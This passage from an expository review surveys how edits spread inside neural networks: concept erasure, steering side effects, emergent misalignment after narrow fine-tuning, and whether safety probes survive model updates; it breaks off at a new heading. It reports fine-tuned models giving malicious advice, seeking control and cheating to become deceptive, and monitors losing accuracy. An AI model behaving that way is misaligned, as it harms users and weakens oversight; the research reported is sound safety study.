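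$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(c_s) \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n) - \epsilon_\theta(c_n) \rVert^2$$

The first term erases the concept, and the second keeps the output for a neutral prompt $c_n$ the same. The formula has no term that preserves the outputs for concepts similar to the erased one.

#### Which neighbours suffer

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds and musical instruments. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 images of each of the others, and checked them with an image classifier. Erasing "English springer" made the model worse at drawing the other dog breeds but left most other concepts intact. Two exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells), which got worse whichever concept the researchers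 erased. The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the rest, so a small change to the model was probably enough to spoil them.

Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't be the only cause of the damage. The asymmetry may come partly from differences in how well the model drew each concept before any erasure.

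The choice of substitute also mattered. Replacing "English springer" with a synonym did little harm but failed to erase the concept. Replacing it with an unrelated concept or an empty prompt did the most harm, and replacing it with a similar breed, the Clumber spaniel, did much less. Similarly, in Nishi and colleagues' three-ring experiment, moving an answer one place along its ring did far less damage than moving it further.

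Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, compared several kinds of neighbour. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the neighbour in the images, for three of the five erasure methods they tested:

| Kind of neighbour | Example (erased, tested) | Before | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks similar | cat, tiger | 85.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
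| Artist with a similar style | Van Gogh, Cézanne | 69.0% | 49.2% | 27.4% | 22.8% |
| Same family | goldfish, koi | 92.1% | 66.9% | 60.1% | 36.7% |
| Other half of a familiar pair | sun, moon | 88.5% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 57.5% |

Damage was greatest for artists and members of the same family. In *EMMA* (2025), another benchmark, most methods that erased Claude Monet also failed on Camille Pissarro. Familiar pairs were damaged about as much as look-alikes, or more, even though some, like salt and pepper, are linked mainly because people mention them together. Concepts can therefore be vulnerable for reasons other than visual resemblance.

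#### Too little spread downwards, too much sideways

After a category is erased, a diffusion model can often still generate its members. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, erased broad categories with six methods and then prompted for specific members. After they erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still produced a vehicle 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 96% before the erasure. Erasing "bird" removed birds from images made with the prompt "a bird" but not from those made with "a red bird".

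The methods also damaged concepts that should have stayed. Erasing "blue couch" left the model unable to draw a blue chair. Accuracy on the concepts to be kept fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and it fell most for those closest to the erased concept. Properties of the erased object sometimes moved to other objects. When the researchers erased "bench" and asked for a wooden bench and a bird, the model drew a wooden bird. Such transfers happened in about 35% of images before erasure and 52% to 61% after.

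The model can draw a car from the word "car" without using the word "vehicle", so an edit tied to "vehicle" does not change how it draws cars, even though the edit implies that cars should change too. ConceptEdit shows the same separation between a concept and its instances.

#### Whether overlap predicts the damage

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that some damage to neighbouring concepts is unavoidable when a concept is erased. They define a concept's region as the set of activations, at one layer, that lead to pictures of it. The overlap $\kappa$ is the fraction of the erased concept's region that other concepts share. To estimate it for "horse", they collected activations from horse prompts and counted how many lay close to an activation for a neighbour such as "donkey" or "mare".

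Their argument runs as follows. Suppose a unit of movement in the activations can change the probability of drawing a horse by at most $L$. To bring that probability from about 1 down to $\varepsilon$ for every prompt, an edit must move the horse activations by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. A share $\kappa$ of the region belongs to other concepts too, so the edit moves some of their activations as well. The average movement $\gamma$ for other concepts is then at least

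$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

If $\kappa$ is above zero, no method can erase the horse completely and leave everything else exactly where it was.

The last step needs another assumption, because even if 80% of the horse region is shared, 80% of the prompts for other concepts don't necessarily fall inside it. Horses might overlap heavily with donkeys and nothing else, in which case most other prompts would be unaffected. An activation can also change without spoiling the image.

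The measurements fit the formula better than this gap in the argument might suggest. These are the results for STEREO, the method that damaged neighbours most:

| Erased concept | Estimated overlap | Neighbours preserved | Movement of neighbours' activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | 75.9 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | 234.2 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | 233.4 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | 240.9 |
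| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | 257.0 |

The ratio of movement to overlap is between 281 and 304 for all five concepts, so the two are almost proportional. However, four of the five are animals with similar overlaps, and the castle's neighbours lost two-thirds of their accuracy despite the low overlap. Tests of five more concepts, with overlaps from 0.37 to 0.83, showed a much weaker trend. Averaged over four methods, neighbour preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as overlap rose.

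None of the 13 methods that Wang and colleagues compared erased the concept from more than 90% of images while preserving more than 80% of its neighbours. With the gentler methods, indirect prompts could also still produce the erased concept. For one of these methods, prompts that only hinted at the concept, as "a jockey at the racetrack" hints at a horse, produced it about a quarter of the time.

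Overlap depends on the network as well as the concepts. "Castle" has an overlap of 0.27 in one version of Stable Diffusion and 0.72 in a larger one, although the similarity in meaning between castles and palaces is the same. "Castle" and "horse" also have similar numbers of neighbours, six and seven. Such differences in overlap favour the interference view, because relatedness in meaning alone would not predict them.

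### Adding or removing a trait's direction

Steering means adding a trait's direction $v$ to the activations at one layer, as with Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and $n$ adjusts for the usual size of activations at that layer. The addition applies to every token, so any later computation that responds to $v$ can change.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how much steering one behaviour changes others. They listed 67 behaviours, such as concision, initiative and refusal, and found directions that reliably controlled 47 to 52 of them in each of three models. They steered each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

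Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, while steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. The number of side effects varied widely between behaviours. In the smallest model, steering initiative affected 36 others, and steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

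Ong and colleagues found that side effects grew almost linearly with steering strength. Halving the strength should therefore roughly halve the side effects, but it should also weaken the intended change. The researchers tested only strengths at which the model still wrote coherent text, so the trend may not hold outside that range. Hewitt's results give some reason for doubt, because one vector steered a model towards different tasks at different strengths.

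#### Why similar directions predict so little

One pattern, ranging from terse answers to longer, more explanatory and more proactive ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Many side effects that look unrelated are therefore partly the same effect. A model steered towards initiative explains more, and a judge then gives it higher scores for several other behaviours. But about half of the side effects remained when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, and answer length alone accounted for at most 19% of them.

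The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, partly because similarity is symmetric, while side effects can depend on which of the two traits is steered. Among pairs that affected each other, 18% to 26% did so in opposite directions. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, for example, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

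This is possible because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction by which one recognizes it. Ong and colleagues predict the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ as

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

where $v_i$ is the steering direction, $W$ estimates how later layers transform it, and $r_j$ is a direction that detects behaviour $j$ in the model's activations. They learn $W$ and $r_j$ from ordinary text, without steering the model. As an example, suppose $W$ leaves vectors unchanged and there are two behaviours:

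| Behaviour | Steering direction $v$ | Detecting direction $r$ | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, -1)$ | +1 | +0.5 |
| B | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(0.5, 1)$ | −0.2 | +1.1 |

Steering A strengthens B, but steering B weakens A, even though the two steering directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. For the side effects expected to be largest, the same formula correctly predicted whether they would be increases or decreases in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting their size, which depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes, regardless of what is steered.

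In the result most relevant to safety, Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a steering direction's similarity to the model's refusal direction and its effect on refusal. Some developers check this similarity and assume that a steering direction is safe if the similarity is low.

Steering may not be worth these side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested two models and compared steering methods with asking for the behaviour in the prompt. No steering method had a stronger intended effect than the prompt without also causing more side effects.

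#### Removing features

Removing a feature doesn't change inputs where the feature is inactive, but it can damage other concepts that use it. SAeUron, one of the 13 erasure methods that Wang and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion, switches off the sparse-autoencoder features linked to a concept. In tests on four animals, it prevented 78% of direct requests from producing the erased animal and preserved 59% of its neighbours. Prompts that only hinted at the animal still produced it 28% of the time. The results varied greatly between animals, probably because only some of them had features that other animals didn't share.

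### How narrow training changes broad conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They asked each model 44 questions and counted the answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not have this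 effect.

The effect is large in other models too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In 2025, Turner and colleagues reached 40% in a 14-billion-parameter model, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

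#### Evidence for a shared persona

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the original model's pre-training text. They ran the 44 questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then steered the model with each of these features and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

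The most powerful feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. The researchers call it the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

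Fine-tuning a model on bad answers can change its answers to unrelated questions. One proposed explanation is that the model learned many characters during pre-training, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character because this makes the bad answers more likely, and the character's other habits then appear in the model's answers to other questions. On this account, the change spreads through a general feature that the model already had.

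The researchers chose the ten features because they could cause misalignment, so adding them was expected to do so. Subtracting them from fine-tuned models reduces misalignment, which is better evidence that the training worked through them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

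Models fine-tuned separately also seem to change in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found similar misalignment directions in different fine-tuned models and used a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another. The misalignment could still come from different attention heads or neurons in each model.

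#### Rival explanations

The explanation that the model simply switches to an evil character is too simple. In the OpenAI experiments, models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. None of these patterns matched the effect of any one feature, and most of the ten features concern sarcasm, satire or fiction. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also cites evidence against a general switch: telling a model to play an evil character produces a different pattern of behaviour.

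The OpenAI researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. This suggests that fine-tuning does more than undo safety training, since this version had none to undo. It already gave some bad answers before fine-tuning, with a score of 7%, but they were confined to a few subjects.

The models might also have copied a general attitude from the wrong answers, since another model wrote them under instructions to be wrong. To test this, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Rewarding wrong answers still caused broad misalignment, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

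A broad change may be easier to learn than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on training questions and on unrelated ones. Such a shift could affect many answers without involving anything like a character, but it is also compatible with the persona account because it may consist largely of persona features.

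#### How far it goes

Some questions bring out the misalignment far more than others, and Zhang and colleagues partly predicted which ones from the model's activations before fine-tuning. The amount of bad data also matters. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with insecure code it appeared only when that code made up 75% of the data. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

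Not all bad training has this effect. Models that learned to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive but did not become broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on ordinary text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

The change is also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment. Fine-tuning it on good health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The general misalignment is therefore partly separate from the habit of writing insecure code, and a developer can remove the misalignment without fully removing the habit.

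### Why some changes spread too little and others too much

| Change | What should have changed but often did not | What changed without good reason |
|---|---|---|
| New definition | Which things belong to the concept | Some unrelated memberships, mostly in the smallest model |
| Erasure from an image generator | Members of an erased category, and images from indirect prompts | Similar concepts and ones the model already drew badly |
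| Steering | Little, since the researchers kept only directions that worked | A third to a half of the other behaviours tested |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Nothing obvious | Answers on many unrelated subjects |

The amount of meaning that depends on a concept does not explain this pattern. Changing a definition should affect every instance of the concept, but it affected few of them. Although bad advice about cars has no logical bearing on how to treat people, it changed that too.

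How the model uses what the developer changed better explains which related concepts an edit affects. Editing a definition makes certain words likely after "The definition of a publisher is", but the model doesn't use those words to classify Victoria University Press. Erasure targets a concept's name, so erasing "vehicle" doesn't affect cars, but erasing "horse" also affects donkeys because the two animals share activations. Steering applies a direction to every token, so it affects anything in the model that responds to that direction.

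Fine-tuning on thousands of different bad answers probably works much like the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found in their study of forgetting. These answers are all bad for the person asking. Training can easily produce all of them through a feature for malicious characters, which also influences answers on other subjects.

Localists can point out that a single direction controls much of emergent misalignment, so it is possible to find and suppress the trait. But changing one direction can still affect many topics. The toxic persona feature is easy to isolate inside the model, yet changing it alters the model's answers about money, health and politics.

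## Does a representation that moves also change in meaning?

Editing and fine-tuning often move a model's internal vectors even when its answers stay the same. The vectors can take new positions (absolute change), or the distances between them can change (relative change). Grindrod and colleagues call relative change "differential instability" and argue that only this kind affects whether people can understand each other.

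Suppose a model represents three words, A, B and C, as points in a plane. One change rotates the whole plane by 90 degrees about the origin, which sends each point $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. Another moves only C.

| | Original | Whole plane rotated | Only C moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 0) |
| C | (1, 4) | (−4, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Distance A–B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
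| Distance A–C | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Distance B–C | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The rotation changes every coordinate but preserves all distances. Moving C changes only one coordinate, yet it makes B C's nearest neighbour instead of A. The distortion $R(D_*)$ that Nishi and colleagues used in their three-ring world compares distances, so it measures relative change.

Whether a change counts as relative can depend on the measure. Rotation about the origin preserves cosines and ordinary distances, but it can change city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. Turning the plane by 45 degrees, for example, raises the city-block distance between A and B from 3 to about 4.2. Grindrod and colleagues mistakenly write that rotation preserves this distance. Adding the same vector to every point preserves distances but not cosines. A and B have a cosine of 1, and adding (0, 3) to both lowers it to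 0.82.

### Aligning two spaces

Two models trained separately have no reason to use the same axes, so researchers usually align their spaces before comparing them. The standard method is orthogonal Procrustes. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the vectors for the same words in two models, in the same order. The method looks for the rotation (or reflection) $R$ that brings the first set as close as possible to the second:

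$$\min_R \lVert XR - Y \rVert_F \quad \text{where } R^\top R = I$$

Since $R$ does not change the length of any vector, minimizing this distance is the same as maximizing the trace of $R^\top X^\top Y$. If $X^\top Y$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, the solution is $R = UV^\top$. No rotation can remove the difference that remains after this alignment. For the three points, alignment removes the whole effect of the rotation but only part of the effect of moving C.

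In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a 2026 post, Jordan McCann compared nine copies of a small language model, Pythia-70M, trained from different random weights. In every internal layer from the second block onwards, a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the activations of the others worse than guessing their average would. After a Procrustes rotation aligned the copies' activations, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance, so much of the difference between the copies was in their axes. McCann has not tested this on large models.

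Nearest-neighbour lists can be compared without aligning the spaces, because each list is compiled within its own space and only the words are compared. According to Grindrod and colleagues, Hamilton and colleagues used both alignment and neighbour lists in 2016 to study how words had changed over time. They aligned spaces built from texts of different periods, then checked that the neighbours of "awful" reflected its known shift from "impressive" to "terrible".

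### What happens to neighbour lists when a language grows

Grindrod and colleagues studied how far word meanings shift when a model learns from more text. They first built a model from Gertrude Stein's *The Making of Americans*, a novel of about 522,000 words that uses only 5,317 distinct words. They represented each word as a vector of counts, recording how often every other word appeared within ten words of it. They then rebuilt the model after adding Ernest Hemingway's "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place," a story of just under 1,500 words.

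Their larger pair of models used Word2vec, a small neural network that learns word vectors by predicting a missing word from its surroundings. They trained one model on 372,194 Wikipedia articles (about 143 million words) and another on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added 15% more text. They report the closest neighbours of four words:

| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Neighbours that stayed on the list |
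|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| know | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |
| can | Very common | Very common | 10 of 10, with two swapped |

In Stein's novel, the words closest to "glass" were "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade". After Hemingway's story, which is set in a café, was added, they were "saucer", "waiter" and "table". The vector for "know" also changed, but its similarity to each word on its list changed only slightly. Its similarity to "understand" rose by about 0.0005. The change did spread through the system, as it must according to the instability objection, but the neighbours of "know" stayed in the same order.

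Grindrod and colleagues conclude from these cases that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how frequently and consistently people use it. They suggest that common words settle into fixed positions relative to one another, and that even a rare word can then move only within that structure. The result for "atomism" fits this explanation, because the word kept most of its neighbours even though its uses rose more than seventyfold.

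Four words are too few to show that resistance is proportional to use. That would require measuring the whole vocabulary. Word2vec also starts from random weights, so two models trained on identical text will differ somewhat. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge this, but without a second run on the same articles, one can't tell how much of the change in "atomism" came from the philosophy text.

These models provide little evidence about edited transformers. They don't answer questions, so they can't be used to test whether stable neighbours go with stable answers. They also give each word one vector, whereas a transformer computes a different vector for "glass" in each sentence. Most importantly, Grindrod and colleagues rebuilt the model after adding text, and "glass" moved because Hemingway used the word differently. An edit changes only some of the weights in a trained network, so it can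 move the representation of a fact without any new text about that fact. Frequent use may not keep facts stable either, since popular facts flipped more often than rare ones in the FACTPROP experiments.

### Drift in the brain

The cells that encode a familiar task or smell can change over days while behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes a study by Driscoll and colleagues in which mice had already learned a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Cells in the posterior parietal cortex gradually changed which part of the maze they responded to most, so a decoder trained on one day's recordings was less accurate the further the test day was from the training day. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* reports that responses in the olfactory cortex also become less correlated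 over days.

One explanation for the stable behaviour is that the drift happens in directions that do not affect downstream brain areas. For example, a downstream cell that adds two inputs gets the same total from (3, 1) as from (1, 3). *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* reviews theoretical work based on this idea, which requires the brain to spread information over many cells. Downstream areas might also adjust to the drift. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) shows that an adaptive readout is easier to keep stable if drift comes partly as abrupt jumps in a few cells. Recordings from parietal and visual cortex did not fit the alternative of a Gaussian random walk.

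Researchers agree less on why drift happens. According to the review *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, it could be a defect the brain must compensate for, something that makes continual learning possible, or a way of marking when an experience took place. The review also cites evidence that the overall structure of activity persists while individual cells change, which resembles relative stability.

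### How features change during training

The parts of an artificial network can adjust to one another during training, so a feature may rotate without losing its function. Following it is difficult, because sparse autoencoders trained separately on each saved version of a model learn partly different features, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for all the versions:

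$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\, a^\theta(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^\theta$$

Here $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation of version $\theta$ on input $x$, and $\sigma$ keeps most features at zero. All versions share the list $f(x)$ of active features, but each has its own matrix $W^\theta_{\text{dec}}$. Each column of that matrix gives one feature's direction, and the column's length shows how strongly the feature is present in that version.

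In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia models. Around step 1,000 of 143,000, most features turned sharply, almost at right angles to their earlier directions. They then rotated slowly, and their final directions were still noticeably similar to those just after the turn. Most features that emerged during training were present in over 60% of the snapshots, although 20 of the 32 snapshots came from before step 10,000.

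The method partly builds in this persistence. It gives each feature one activity level per input, shared by all versions of the model, so a feature that began to respond to different inputs would probably appear as one feature fading and another emerging. Some turnover still seems real. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that detectors for abstract grammatical categories replaced detectors for particular tokens, even after accuracy had levelled off.

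#### Features that stay in place but change their use

A feature can also keep its direction but become active in different contexts. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026, *Feature Drift*) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat models built from them. The autoencoders still worked, with reconstruction only 7% to 8% worse. But on about 13% to 17% of tokens, the activations of the base and chat models had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of their 100 active features, or 10% to 50% of the features active in either model.

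Fine-tuning changed little here if a feature's meaning is its direction, but if meaning depends on when the feature is active and what the network does with it, as Smith suggested, it can change even if the direction doesn't move. Galichin and colleagues chose these tokens because the models diverged on them, so the sets of active features probably overlap more on other tokens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also found that fine-tuning repurposed features shared with the base model and suppressed features that only the base model used.

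#### Movement after an edit

Studies of editing mostly report how far each representation moves from its original position. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared the representations of 1,000 factual prompts in Llama 3 before and after 3,000 edits. The representations shifted markedly with AlphaEdit and much less with DeltaEdit, the paper's own method. Yang and colleagues measured how far the representations of ten neighbouring prompts moved after each edit to an Olmo 3 model. These moved less with FisherEdit than with AlphaEdit, mainly in the first edited layer. Neither comparison removes rotation or shift common to all the representations, so neither shows how far the facts moved relative to one another.

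### When an old probe or steering direction still works

Developers use probes to monitor models for things like harmful requests. A linear probe is a simple classifier that gives an activation vector $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$, so only movement along $w$ affects it. A ROME edit adds the same vector $L$ to the edited layer's output for every input, multiplied by a number $s$ that depends on the input. It therefore changes the score of a probe at that layer by

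$$s\,(w \cdot L)$$

With $L = (-4, 4)$ and $s = 0.1$, the score of a probe with $w = (1, 0)$ falls by 0.4, while the score of one with $w = (1, 1)$ doesn't change. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the weight vector of a probe for an unrelated property will usually be nearly at right angles to $L$, so a single edit should rarely change the probe's classification. Many edits or fine-tuning could have a much larger effect.

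In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, updated the models in twelve ways, and applied the old probes unchanged. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

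The information was usually still in the model. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also ran unlabelled prompts through both versions of a model and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. The map repaired all 111 cases that needed repair, though a case counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or reached an AUC of 0.70.

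A large rotation doesn't necessarily harm a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC never fell by more than 0.015 on either of two test sets, and it often rose. If the turn were the only cause of error, a probe should keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. For the successors trained on another model's reasoning, that would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Some of the turn was probably at right angles to the probe's weight vector $w$, so it didn't affect the probe's output.

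These results conflict less with Duan's than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, the same prompt set Duan used for the most stable type of probe. A probe for a broad property like harmfulness may still work after an update that breaks a probe for something as specific as a phone number.

#### Whether relative position is more stable

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests this with probes that read an activation's angles to a set of anchor examples instead of its coordinates. After one round of refusal training on Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary probes lost 8.1 points of accuracy. Probes with global anchors lost an average of 0.1 to 1.2 points across the updates tested on that model, but probes with local anchors did worse than ordinary probes.

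Relative positions can change too. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the accuracy of probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training. Rotation accounted for only about half of the drift, and undoing the rest required stretching or skewing the space along 16 to 64 directions. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that probes did not transfer better between models whose spaces aligned better overall.

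#### Steering directions

Old steering directions are harder to judge, because the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that these two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. When they mapped directions from one model to another, probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance, while steering kept less of its effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models.

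A steering vector taken from one model often works partially in a closely related model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors from instruction-tuned models gave their base models 28% to 38% of the improvement in mathematics that the base models got from their own vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy throughout the training of OLMo 3. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but early directions could still steer the finished chat model. A similarity of 0.3 is far above chance in so many dimensions, and steering more strongly can partly make up for a poor match.

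A developer can therefore have some confidence in an old probe after quantization, and probably after a few small edits. After fine-tuning, the developer needs to retest the probe and any steering direction, however small or large the rotation is.

### Whether relative stability answers the instability objection

Relative stability answers much of the objection as it applies to communication. In a summary for a general audience, Grindrod notes that the introduction of the word "Brexit" may have affected the meaning of "Europe" but doesn't seem to have affected "kettle". The neighbour lists show how this is possible in a holistic system. They don't show that meanings stay strictly the same, since every similarity for "know" changed a little. But people who share most of a word's neighbours have similar meanings for it, and that may be enough for most conversations.

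A critic can ask how similar meanings must be for communication to succeed. Grindrod and colleagues reply that successful communication may be a matter of degree. For example, someone who says they like peas and is then served marrowfat peas, which they dislike, discovers a difference in meaning that had never mattered before. They also suggest that researchers could find the threshold by observing when people complain of being misunderstood. Both replies are reasonable, but neither provides a numerical threshold that a developer could check after an edit.

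Neighbour lists also leave out how the rest of the network uses a vector. Suppose an edit moved every month one place along the ring that the months form in Llama 3. The distances between months would stay the same, but December would be where January was, and later layers would process it as January. Comparing the months with other words, such as "Christmas", would reveal the problem. If the edit rotated every vector in the layer, no such comparison would reveal it, but the model would fail because its later layers would still be fitted to the old positions. The shared shift that Palit and colleagues found is a milder case of the same problem.

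Relations between words don't settle what the words refer to. In a version of a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, people on a distant planet exactly like Earth write the same sentences about their own footballer called Messi. A model trained there could have the same vectors as one trained here, but its "Messi" would refer to a different man. Grindrod and colleagues set aside the related worry that models of this kind only simulate meaning. They also mention that meaning might determine how people use words, rather than the other way round. In that case, stable neighbours would be evidence of stable meanings, but the meanings wouldn't consist of those relations.

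Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, so an edit that updates a model with this fact should move his representation relative to those of the two clubs. If their relative positions stayed exactly the same, the edit would have failed. But an edit that wrongly placed him at Real Madrid might rearrange his neighbours just as much. Which edit is correct depends on the club Messi actually joined, so we can't judge an edit by the amount of relative movement alone.

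## Where the comparison with a network of words fails

People often picture meaning as a network with a node for each word or concept and a link for each relation. If a language model worked this way, an edit would change one node and the effect would spread along the links. This picture comes from research on how people search their memories, not on what happens when someone changes a memory.

### Semantic memory and spreading activation

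In *Semantic Memory*, Quillian (1966) described a computer model of how people store word meanings. He turned dictionary definitions into small diagrams of linked nodes. Each meaning of a word has exactly one "type node", which heads its definition. When that meaning occurs in another word's definition, a "token node" stands for it and points back to the type node. The definition of "machine" can therefore point to "typewriter" instead of repeating what the memory holds about typewriters.

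Such a memory would be easy to edit because it stores each definition only once. If someone corrects the definition of "typewriter", every search that reaches it from "machine" or "office" finds the corrected version, without any further edits.

Quillian's program compares two words by following the links outward from both and tagging every node it reaches. He described the result as two slowly expanding spheres of activated nodes. A node with tags from both words represents something their meanings share. For "cry" and "comfort", one such node is "sad", and the program writes that crying can be making a sad sound and that comforting can be making something less sad.

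Collins and Loftus developed this into a theory of spreading activation in 1975. *Spreading activation in nonverbal memory networks* (Foster, Wakefield and colleagues, 2016) explains that its links run both ways and vary in strength. "Raspberry" has a strong link to "blackberry" and a weaker one to "orange". Activation spreads to a node's direct neighbours, then to their neighbours, and weakens with distance, according to *A research report on a novel typological study*, a paper on Chinese idioms. The theory explains why people recognize "tiger" as a real word faster after seeing "cat" than after "screwdriver".

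Applied to an edited model, the picture makes four predictions:

- The effects of an edit fade with each link.
- They run along a link in both directions.
- They don't depend on the wording or language of the question, because every wording leads to the same node.
- They pass between nodes that stay distinct.

Collins and Loftus introduced two-way links. Quillian's links ran one way, and he noted that recognizing an object from its properties would also require reverse links.

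### Do the effects fade with each link?

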